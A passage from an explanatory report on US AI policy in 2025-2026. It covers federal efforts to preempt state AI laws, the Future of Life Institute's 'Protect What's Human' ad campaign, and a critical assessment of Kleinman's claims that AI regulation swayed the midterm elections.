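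The Trump administration has moved against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In November 2025, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed policy statement that federal rules already preempt state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

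At the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws, but federal pressure can affect state laws without one. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled.

### Protect What's Human

FLI also tries to influence voters directly. On 9 February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation that could spend up to $8 million. It began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the campaign was meant to take the debate outside Washington and Silicon Valley, and that several of the states were considering AI laws.

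The narrator of one 60-second advertisement asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Another advertisement celebrates the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." These slogans can appeal to people with very different worries about AI, but they do not identify a bill for viewers to support, which makes it hard to judge what the money achieved.

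Kleinman's part in the campaign is unknown, and the launch announcement does not mention him. FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, spoke for the campaign at the launch, along with Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. As head of US policy, Kleinman probably had some say in a campaign about US regulation, but there is no evidence that he designed or ran it.

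### The midterm elections

The phrase "pro-human" soon became the name of a wider movement. In March 2026 FLI joined the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and others in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Two days after the midterm elections of 3 November, Kleinman claimed in *Statement: The pro-human movement is winning* (2026) that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He said they had also rebuked candidates who took Silicon Valley's money and had not shown that they were "pro-human".

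Independent reporting gives this limited support. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, though they thought the result might prove a turning point for the industry. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress in January, but a party can win that widely for many reasons. A voter who was angry about prices, for example, may have chosen a candidate who also happened to favour AI regulation. To show that AI moved votes, Kleinman would need surveys of why people voted as they did, or a comparison of otherwise similar candidates who differed on AI, and he offered neither.

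His claim about Silicon Valley's money is easier to test. Much of that money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. That September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules. Kleinman did not name any candidate they had supported or any race they had lost. Even a full list of results would need careful reading, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway and lower it by spending on close races.

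AI companies do not always oppose state laws, either. Stan also reported that OpenAI has asked California to toughen a law the company once fought. OpenAI's chief strategist, Chris Lehane, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism".
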